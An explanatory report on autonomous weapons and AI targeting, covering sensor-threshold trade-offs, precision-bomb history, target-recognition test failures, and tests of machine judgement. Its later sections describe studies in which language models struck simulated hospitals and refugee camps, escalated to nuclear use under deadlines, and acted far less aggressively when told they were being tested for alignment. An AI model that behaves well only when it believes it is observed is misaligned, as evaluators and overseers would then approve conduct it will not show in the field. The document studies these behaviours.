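The threshold is how closely an object must match a target before the software reports it as one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real targets. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) worked out this trade-off in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* for a munition that searches an area by itself and attacks the first object it classifies as a target.

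In their first scenario, the munition sweeps once over a rectangle that contains one real target and an average of 25 false ones, meaning harmless objects that might fool the software. They assumed a fairly good sensor. If d is the chance of recognising the real target when the munition reaches it, and f is the chance of mistaking any one false target for it, then

f = d / (100 − 99d)

The munition is most likely to hit the real target when the threshold is set so that d is 72% and f is about 2.5%. At that setting, it attacks the real target on 53.5% of flights, a false target on 31.8%, and nothing on the rest. More than a third of its attacks are therefore on false targets, even though the software misclassifies only one harmless object in forty.

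A planner who won't accept false attacks on more than 20% of flights can tighten the threshold. The munition then hits the real target on 48.3% of flights. This seems a good tradeoff, since hits fall by about 5 percentage points and false attacks fall by nearly 12.

Limiting false attacks sometimes prevents most of the correct ones too. In another scenario, the army knows roughly where the target is, but the munition spirals outwards over a circle containing nearly 400 false targets. The best fixed threshold gives 61.5% correct attacks and 38.5% false ones. Capping false attacks at 20% cuts the correct ones to 5.7%, which makes the weapon nearly useless. Kish and colleagues found that the munition did much better if it could change its threshold in flight, in effect switching off its sensor once it had left the area where the target was likely to be. This is a military argument for the kind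 of limit on area that the ICRC wants for humanitarian reasons.

They also found that without a cap on false attacks, the best strategy in some scenarios is to loosen the threshold during the flight until, by the end, the munition attacks anything it meets. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It follows from the goal they gave the munition, because a warhead that comes down unused achieves nothing. Even with better software, whoever sets the cap still has to decide how many wrong attacks to accept.

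Armies have their own reason to avoid attacking false targets, since a munition that blows up a tractor can't go on to find a tank. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) reports that earlier analyses had found the rate of false target attacks to be the most critical factor in whether wide area search munitions succeed. That rate depends on the place as well as the sensor. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks in a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than in a search for a command van near a highway junction.

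The incentive not to waste munitions gives civilians some protection, but it weakens as munitions get cheaper. An army that can't spare three of its ten munitions may not mind wasting three if it has ten thousand. The models also treat every false target alike, whether it is a decoy, a rock or a bus full of people.

### How capability might enlarge harm

The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces leave many alone because they lack the time or weapons, or see no point in attacking. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that AI could remove much of this restraint, though he is writing about decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. Where human analysts might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year, he writes, an AI system could generate fifty a day, which would be more than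 18,000 a year. Even if every strike were lawful and hit its intended target, there could be far more destruction than before. In the formula, this harm comes from N and c, so a lower p doesn't prevent it.

Autonomous weapons could remove the other limit, the supply of people and aircraft to carry out the strikes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main reasons for making weapons more autonomous, and cites an American programme to field thousands of autonomous drones at a fraction of the cost of traditional aircraft. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that armed forces have also adapted to precision weapons and unmanned vehicles by building whole structures devoted to finding targets.

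Shereshevsky calls his argument theoretical. He leaves open whether an army fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI, or would attack as widely as its human staff could manage. Commanders can also limit N by order. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that American rules of engagement are stricter than the law of war because they also include policy. But a limit that exists only as policy is easier to drop than one that comes from a shortage of bombs.

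**A lower threshold for war.** N also depends on how many wars there are. Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die, and Noel Sharkey has argued that fewer body bags coming home would mean fewer disincentives to war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes the same argument and adds that journalists and civilian leaders would find it harder to learn what happened on a battlefield with fewer people.

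Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, reply that nobody can do this calculation, because it would require predicting wars that haven't happened and how the length and severity of each would affect the next. They also think autonomous weapons may change war so much that comparing its frequency before and after makes little sense. These are good reasons to distrust any numerical estimate, but they aren't evidence that the fear is wrong, and Blanchard and Taddeo say they don't rule it out.

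Two drones running the same software and approaching a truck from the same direction will probably make the same mistake about it, whereas two soldiers may disagree. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of harmless object, which a munition attacks 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, or 10% on average given the mix of objects in the area. If one munition has already attacked an object by mistake, the chance that a second would attack it too rises to 14.5%, because the object is probably the kind attacked 20% of the time.

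Correlated errors matter most when one machine is supposed to check another. In Jacques's simulations of a munition with a weak warhead in an area with many false targets, requiring a second munition to confirm each target raised the chance of success from 14% to 38%, assuming the two munitions' errors were independent. With the correlated errors in his other example, two munitions would wrongly agree about 45% more often than if their errors were independent. Shared errors don't by themselves raise the expected harm of separate strikes, but they concentrate it, because a mistake that a single crew might make once could occur across a whole fleet at about the same time.

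More capable targeting autonomy can also bring more users, and worse ones. The formula omits deliberate misuse, since a government that means to destroy a village's well and does so has made no error.

In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Marius Bales and Max Mutschler apply this to the war in Yemen. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched more than 25,000 air raids there between 2015 and 2022. Over a third hit civilian sites such as farms, markets, fishing boats and water plants, and for another 39% nobody could identify the target. Bales and Mutschler think the coalition was trying to make enemy-held areas unliveable. They argue that carpet bombing most of these sites with unguided bombs would have seemed a waste of resources, and that precision made them worth attacking.

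In their article *A New Autocratic Way of War?* (2025), Bales and Mutschler infer an intention to attack civilians from the pattern of the strikes, which does not prove it. Governments can also attack civilians without accurate weapons, as the Allies did when they bombed cities in the Second World War. Bales and Mutschler's best evidence is that Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more closely to military targets when they flew in Syria under American command, with American intelligence and targeting rules. They attribute the difference to the democratic state that led the coalition. Gaza is harder for their theory to explain, because a democracy has used precise weapons there and caused immense civilian harm. They suggest that the weakening of checks on the Israeli government may be part of the reason, though that makes their theory harder to test. If they are right that politics decides how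 a government uses accuracy, the effect of better autonomous weapons will depend a good deal on who buys them.

### The precedent of precision-guided bombs

Armed forces have already seen one large improvement in accuracy. According to Human Rights Watch, guided weapons made up 8% of the bombs dropped in the 1991 Gulf War, about a third of those dropped on Yugoslavia in 1999, and roughly 65% in Afghanistan soon afterwards. They also became much cheaper. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smarter' bombs still hit civilians*, from 2002, compares laser-guided bombs that could cost $250,000 with a $20,000 kit that turned ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones.

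Phillip Meilinger, in *Sanctuary from Above* (2015), credits these weapons with greatly reducing civilian casualties from air power. Armed Forces Journal's *Lowering risk* cites low civilian death tolls as evidence, including fewer than 500 in the 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo.

*The “New Warfare” and the New American Calculus of War* (Conetta, 2002) estimated that the number of civilians killed per bomb was two or three times as high in Afghanistan as in the Kosovo war, even though the share of bombs that were guided had doubled. The Christian Science Monitor mentions an estimate of four times as high.

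Deaths per bomb is a poor measure, however. If one guided bomb destroys a bridge that once took thirty unguided ones, deaths per bomb may rise while deaths per bridge fall. The number of bombs did drop sharply. The Christian Science Monitor puts the total for the 1991 Gulf War at 250,000 bombs and missiles, while Human Rights Watch counted 29,199 bombs in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a shorter war with a much larger aim. Accuracy seems to have reduced the number of bombs used within a single war, but it may have increased the number of wars. Conetta argues that the promise of quick, clean campaigns made American leaders more willing to use force, but he gives equal weight to the collapse of the Soviet Union, and nobody can separate the two effects.

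A better-supported worry is that commanders used the new accuracy to attack targets they would once have left alone. The writer Fred Kaplan, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, said that the accuracy of smart bombs had "emboldened commanders" in Kosovo to aim more bombs at targets that required such accuracy, which led to more frequent misses. Conetta (2017) later listed American strikes that mistakenly hit wedding parties, hospitals and refugee camps, and thought that perhaps none would have happened without undue faith in precision.

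Official American figures fit this pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Airstrikes Iraq and Syria Versus Drone Strikes Pakistan Yemen and Somalia* used them to calculate that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed an average of 0.19 civilians per strike, about twenty times the rate for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The two campaigns had different targets, and a man in a house among his relatives is harder to hit without killing civilians than a fighting position is, so the gap does not show that drones are less accurate than crewed aircraft.

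Human Rights Watch found both effects in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of the bombing did little harm to civilians, especially where planners had months to choose the weapon, the angle and the time of day. The group's researchers heard of only one case in which aircraft mistook a civilian vehicle for a target, whereas American aircraft had bombed many civilian convoys in Yugoslavia.

The exception was the fifty hurried strikes that American forces launched on Iraqi leaders, which depended on speed and precision. The forces located some of the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within 100 metres. In Baghdad, a circle with that radius takes in many homes. None of the fifty strikes killed its intended target. In the four that Human Rights Watch investigated closely, 42 civilians died.

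Guided bombs improved the aim, but people still chose the target. Recognition software is supposed to improve that choice too, so it could reduce errors that guided bombs couldn't. It wouldn't have helped with the satellite phones, because a camera over Baghdad can't show which house Saddam Hussein is in.

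## Tests of target-recognition software

Target-recognition software can reduce wrong strikes only if it works about as well in the field as it did in testing. Public evidence is limited, but most of it shows accuracy falling steeply when the place, weather, sensor or viewing angle changes. Engineers can recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining the software on images of the new conditions, if they have the images and the time.

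### How the software learns

Most current systems use neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. People draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label each box, for example as a tank or a truck. The network produces its own boxes and labels for the same images. A training program measures how far these differ from the human ones and adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the difference. After many rounds, the developers test the network on labelled images kept out of training.

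For each object it detects in a new image, the trained network produces a box, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training reinforces the use of any clue that leads to the right label, whether from the vehicle itself or the ground it stands on.

### How testers score it

Testers first have to decide what counts as finding a target. They commonly compare the box the software draws around an object with the box a person drew, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if the result is at least 0.5. Karlson and colleagues scored a detector at 90.7% under that rule and, on the same images, at 76.2% with a threshold of 0.75.

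Those scores are for "average precision", which combines two simpler measures:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real targets

Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed targets. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, which the tester varies by lowering the confidence threshold so that the software reports more objects. An average precision of 30% is poor, but it doesn't mean the software is wrong 70% of the time.

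To see which objects the software mistakes for which, testers use a table of right and wrong calls, known as a confusion matrix. Suppose two programs each look at 500 tanks and 500 civilian trucks. (These figures are invented.)

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks labelled "tank" | 455 | 495 |
| Tanks labelled "truck" | 45 | 5 |
| Trucks labelled "truck" | 495 | 455 |
| Trucks labelled "tank" | 5 | 45 |
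| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

Programs A and B have the same accuracy, but A's errors are mostly missed tanks, while B mistakes nine times as many civilian trucks for tanks as A does. This difference would matter even more on a road with few tanks and many trucks. The table also doesn't show which side the tanks belong to.

Testers can also leave out hard cases. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions that they may disregard missed targets that are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. This is fair to the developer, but the detection rate then excludes some of the targets that an enemy has tried hardest to hide.

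### The record before 2025

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, which its sensor viewed at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

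This test is the best-known example of brittleness in targeting software, but the evidence for it is only a general's summary. He gave a rough percentage, but not the number of images or separate figures for missed missiles and false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change made the software perform worse.

A company demonstration from October 2020 is even weaker evidence, but it shows a more alarming mistake. An executive of a military sensor firm said the algorithm he was presenting could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports that the same video showed a person walking in a car park and a tree marked as identical targets. One video can't establish an error rate, but it does show that a program can do the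 task its maker advertises and fail at a more important one.

The most complete test record is for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name now covers both the recognition models and Maven Smart System, a separate platform that displays the models' detections alongside other intelligence and that American forces use to plan strikes. The accuracy figures below are for the recognition models.

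Accounts of Project Maven's first deployment disagree. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that after a week the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. UAS Vision reports that the team had by then revised the algorithm six times in about eight days. But Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book on the project in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

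Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. If software finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video but also reports 100 that aren't there, it has found 80% of the vehicles, and 56% of its detections are false. Neither account specifies which measure it uses.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's error rate was therefore about two and a half times as high. The summary doesn't specify whether the analysts saw the same images or had longer to look, and it gives no false alarm rates. It also says that the training data came mostly from deserts and that accuracy dropped elsewhere.

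Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, gave figures for that drop in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. When the Maven team took software that worked tolerably in deserts to the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, its accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, it couldn't recognise tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. That range covers the whole Ukrainian deployment, which also involved new terrain and new vehicles, so it doesn't measure the effect of snow alone.

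The software also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. A weapon with that weakness might attack a wrecked tank while a farmer is towing it away.

The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had their contractors retrain the algorithms. Scores began to rise, but Manson doesn't say how far. She also says the Maven team struggled to judge whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% figure may come from a later effort to establish one. Either way, one comparison is a weak basis for a general claim about people and machines.

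### Exercises and drones since 2025

Developers have since replaced much of this software, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how well armies' current software performs. Armies have published few newer figures.

In November 2025 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division added target recognition to Ivy Sting 2, one of a series of exercises in Colorado. According to the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a press briefing transcript, the division had spent the previous week training AI models on the "hulks", old vehicles that soldiers use for target practice. A drone then filmed the range, and the software labelled one of the hulks as a tank. That label started an artillery mission, and a person checked the image before anyone fired.

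The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that the software had made the process faster but that he couldn't say by how much. Asked how effective it was, he said the division had proved the concept against one target whose location it roughly knew. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reports that the next step was to add more targets and have the software distinguish between them. The exercise therefore mostly tested the connection between camera and gun. Because the division trained the models on the range's own hulks, the result doesn't show how well they would recognize other vehicles elsewhere.

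Target recognition is harder for software that runs on the weapon itself. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that target recognition "has not been successful" on American drones meant to find and attack ships by themselves, although the software sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer after training on a large collection of images from the region. She told The Wire China that a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera.

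Some American planners would accept such errors at sea. They told Manson that once civilian ships have had time to leave an area, anything still there is probably hostile, so the software only needs to detect that something is present. This approach relies on civilian ships having left and makes little use of the software's ability to distinguish between targets. Manson points out that it also does nothing to protect the planners' own ships.

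### Radar images from new places and angles

Academic researchers publish their methods and error rates in full, though they usually test on older or civilian targets. For more than 25 years, the main test for software that recognises vehicles in radar images has been MSTAR, a public set of pictures of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now identify about 99% of them correctly.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around each vehicle. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The network had learned to recognise the ground, which looks much the same in the training and test images of each type of vehicle. Other researchers had warned of this flaw as early as 2004.

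Shaya then ran the same check on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger image collection that covers 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of setting. The network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya tested it on images from a factory area, city streets and woodland.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar places | Accuracy in new places |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
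| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new places, the background caused the network to make errors, and it was more accurate when the background was hidden. Guessing would have been right 2.5% of the time. The test is harder than battlefield use in one respect, because confusing two models of car would seldom matter to an army. Software that only had to distinguish tanks from cars might do much better. But developers who tested the network only in familiar places would have seen no sign of the problem.

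Accuracy also depends on the radar's angle above the horizon. Shaya trained networks on images taken from some angles and tested them on others, always with the same amount of training data. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, accuracy averaged 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the image collection, had already reported that its authors "have not found a good method" for handling such changes of scene and angle.

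In another of Shaya's experiments, the training data included images of most vehicles from the test angle but left out that angle for a few. The network recognised those few only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any vehicle from that angle, because it mislabelled most of them as vehicles it had been trained on from that angle. An army is likely to collect many pictures of enemy tanks and few of local farm machinery. If software for weapons behaves in the same way, adding more pictures of tanks could make it more likely to label a civilian's tractor as a tank.

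### Ordinary cameras in snow and rain

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a group of European defence companies and research institutes tested general-purpose detectors on military scenes. The 3,316 video frames come from Norway, in snow, and from France, with some rain. They show people, cars and vans as well as military vehicles such as T-72 tanks, sometimes partly hidden by trees. The group keeps the images private, so no public model can have trained on them.

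The best of the eight families of detector reached an average precision of nearly 30%. The test was easier than the task a weapon would have to perform, because the testers put tanks, cars and vans in a single "vehicle" class, so a detector didn't have to distinguish a van from a tank. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the right setting is still crucial.

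### Whether larger and more general models help

A model trained on millions of varied images might depend less on accidental clues, such as the colour of the ground, but the evidence so far is mixed.

The larger model did no better on radar images. Shaya compared SARATR-X, which its developers had trained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. They scored the same on the normal MSTAR test. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network 73.3%, so SARATR-X had learned even more from the background. In new places, it scored 16.8%. An earlier comparison had ranked the two types of network in the opposite order, but both scored below 20%.

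Results were more favourable on foggy city streets. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, a general model that looks for whatever objects a user describes in words, reached an average precision of 34.3% on foggy street scenes without special training for them. A narrower detector trained on clear-weather street scenes reached 29.6%. The general model scored twice as high on trucks but lower on people (33.4% against 38.9%). Someone choosing software for a weapon might care more about the score for people than the average.

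The best result in that comparison, 47.1%, came from combining the general model with a specialised one and adapting it to fog. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for vehicles seen from the air, with adapted detectors beating general ones by more than 50%. Liezenga and colleagues also found that bigger models did better than smaller ones, though none did well.

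Larger models have therefore narrowed the gap between test and field performance in some conditions, but local adaptation still matters more. None of these tests included the largest general AI models of 2026, which can use context in ways older detectors can't and might well recognise a burnt-out tank or a combine harvester. It is unclear whether they could do so from a small munition, because they need far more computing power than a cheap drone carries, and jamming can cut the link to a data centre.

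Developers can also make artificial training images, which is useful because they cannot easily photograph an enemy's missile launchers from every angle and in all weathers. A simulator can show the same launcher in snow, at dusk and from overhead. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) presents a method for turning colour images into infrared ones for places where developers have no infrared data. These methods should help with changes that developers have anticipated. However, simulated snow may differ from real snow in ways that a person would never notice but that affect a network's output, so developers still need some real images to check the result.

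### Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

Falling accuracy would be less dangerous if the confidence scores fell with it. A detector is calibrated when its scores match its accuracy. For example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. The Air Force program was badly calibrated in its second test, with 90% confidence and about 25% accuracy.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection under changed conditions, explains that calibration often breaks when the setting changes. The detector's confidence scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ between types of object. Engineers normally correct the scores by checking them against labelled images, but those images have to come from the conditions in which the detector is used, and an army that has just arrived somewhere new may not have any.

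Bad calibration also undermines human review. At Ivy Sting, Ellis said that the software passed some cases to a person to decide and was "very highly confident" in others that it had found a tank. If the confidence scores are too high, some wrong detections will get high scores, and a busy reviewer has least reason to question those. If a weapon fires whenever the score passes a threshold, nobody reviews the detection first.

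One remedy is to let the software label an object "unknown". This works best for objects that look like nothing in the training images. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks often assign unjustifiably high confidence to unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. Its method slightly changes the network's internal numbers and measures how much the answer varies. An answer that changes easily suggests that the object may be new. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that a different method makes substantially fewer confident mistakes of this kind without rejecting more of the familiar objects.

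This is real progress on the problem of the tractor that looks like a tank, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed targets. A commander who is losing tanks may want the software to reject fewer doubtful objects.

Enemies also cause errors on purpose. Camouflage produces missed targets and decoys produce false alarms, and tests on vehicles parked in the open provide little information about either. Tricks that wouldn't fool a person can fool software. Popular Science describes an experiment in which an object-recognition program mistook an apple for an iPod because of a paper label. Developers can add disguised targets to the training images, but software trained to recognize disguised tanks may also mistake more other objects for tanks. If fighters disguise their vehicles as civilian ones, much of the harm from these added errors will fall on civilians.

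### Secrecy and selective disclosure

Outsiders see very little of the testing that armed forces do. Kraus notes that the Pentagon has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years and keeps its budget classified. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the project's achievements that its models have improved to "meet or exceed human" performance, but it gives no figures and doesn't name the objects, places or people in the comparison. The claim may be true of some tasks, but outsiders can't check which.

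Officials disclose more about speed than about accuracy. CSIS, drawing on public and unpublished material, reports that Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. CSIS gives no error rate for the system's detections, so outsiders cannot estimate how many of those strikes hit the wrong target.

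Which test results become public depends on who wants to release them. Companies show successful demonstrations to sell products, and the failure in the 2020 video became known only because a viewer noticed it. Simpson described the Air Force's bad result while urging better training data. The known failures may therefore be worse than average, and the advertised successes are probably better than average.

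Much of the public record on Maven also comes from one reporter, Manson. The public learned of the comparison with human analysts, the collapses in performance in the Philippines and Ukraine, the early errors in Somalia and the trouble with drones at sea through her work or accounts of it. She interviewed hundreds of people, but these reports are not independent measurements, and most readers can't see the test results behind them.

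The agency has started a pilot scheme to accredit recognition models. Outsiders could judge those models far better if the agency published a table of each model's errors by object type and conditions. Armed forces have a reason to refuse, since an enemy could use the same table to learn where the software fails.

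## Tests of machine judgement about the use of force

Even complete data on recognition errors wouldn't show whether a machine can judge when to hold fire. Software can correctly label a tank without determining whether its crew is surrendering, whether a bus is about to pass, or whether destroying the tank is important enough to justify risking the people on the bus. An ordinary detector can't assess any of this, and fixed rules, such as a minimum distance from bystanders, cover only the situations engineers anticipated.

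### DARPA's tests of ethical difficulty

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on measuring this kind of judgement. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) built a test for autonomous systems and tried it on a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They broke five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things a simulator can record. They flew the drone in 215 set-ups that varied how many civilians there were, how close they were, and how well hidden the target was.

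The drone was good at classifying enemies, civilians and vehicles, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets for attack when civilians were close by, even in the easier set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

This isn't very surprising, because the listed conditions for engaging a target are a confident detection, several views of the object and a consistent label, and none of these concerns who is standing nearby. The result therefore shows that software can recognize targets well without showing restraint, but not that it can't learn restraint. A tester who only counted completed missions would have missed this lack of restraint.

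The scores can mislead. Each check has an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100, but in the example for spotting vehicles the difficulty comes from rain, fog, altitude and time of day, which make the vehicles harder to see without making the ethical choice harder. In another example, a system passes two checks, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and scores 30. If it fails the easier check, its score rises to 80, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 50%. A buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

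Another DARPA program, In the Moment, funds research on making software decide as a particular person would. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) came out of that program. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes similar work on medical triage, in which researchers steered small AI models towards high or low levels of traits such as fairness and risk aversion. A model scores well in such a test by matching the chosen person, so if the method carried over to targeting, a model that matched a careless commander could also score well.

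All of this is still research. REBAR, from May 2026, is a demonstration on one simulated drone, and Diller and colleagues say that adapting it to a new kind of mission takes experts a lot of work.

### Language models choosing targets

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have reopened the question of machine judgement because they learn from large amounts of text rather than from rules written in advance. Given a description of a new situation, they can recommend an action and explain why.

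*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three models chose targets. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in a 14-turn air war. Every turn, each country could take three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that also serve civilians, such as power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model.

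| | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The menu named the hospital as a hospital, so these weren't recognition errors. The strikes also became more harmful as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on real attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

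Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns can take up to 252 actions in a run. LLaMA's civilian strikes were therefore about 1.4% of its possible actions, and Gemini's about 0.4%. A model that almost always avoids hospitals can still hit a hospital in many of its wars if it makes enough decisions in each.

Drinkall counted an answer as good if it did not strike a civilian target. That is a fair minimum, but it leaves the difficult cases unscored. Whether a strike on a bridge is lawful, for example, depends on what it achieves and who is on the bridge, and the menu included neither detail. Drinkall also acknowledges that filling half the menu with strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the experiment had no human players for comparison. Some officers might also have bombed the power stations. All three models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current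 ones.

### Sensitivity to wording and deadlines

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each of 20 models played a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompt described each of five things as "low" or "high": the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The model rated its willingness to order the war from 0 to 100. Each model answered all 32 combinations ten times in each of two versions of the prompt, for a total of 12,800 answers.

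The two versions differed by one sentence, which told the model that it was being "tested for alignment with human values". Adding it cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell the most, from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factors most influenced the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence in 17 of the 20 models. Adding it made civilian victims the strongest influence in 12, mainly because success and public support had less effect. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the effect of civilian victims.

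He didn't define a correct answer or ask any people the same questions. But starting a war to force a change of policy would normally be illegal, so there is a good case that the score should have been close to zero every time. The more serious problem is that if a language model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, an army could approve it based on behaviour it won't show in the field. A tank detector doesn't pose this problem, because it works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

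Time pressure also seems to matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. GPT-5.2 was passive in games without an early deadline, losing to both other models and using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those games. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, however badly they were losing.

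The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the change. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and nuclear strategy is very different from targeting by a drone over a road. Still, anyone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it far too timid to do what it did in the deadline games.

Payne describes two earlier experiments, both from 2024, that found similar tendencies in older models. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Drinkall adapted his simulation from theirs. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. This is the only one of all these experiments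 that compared models with human experts, and the models it used are now several generations old.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a public dispute began over the reliability of language models in weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

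In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day (Amodei, 2026). He objects that today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He adds that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be trusted to show the critical judgement of professional soldiers, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon didn't accept.

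The government's reply was mostly about authority. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control doesn't belong to "a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The military also says people make the final decisions when it uses AI in the Iran conflict.

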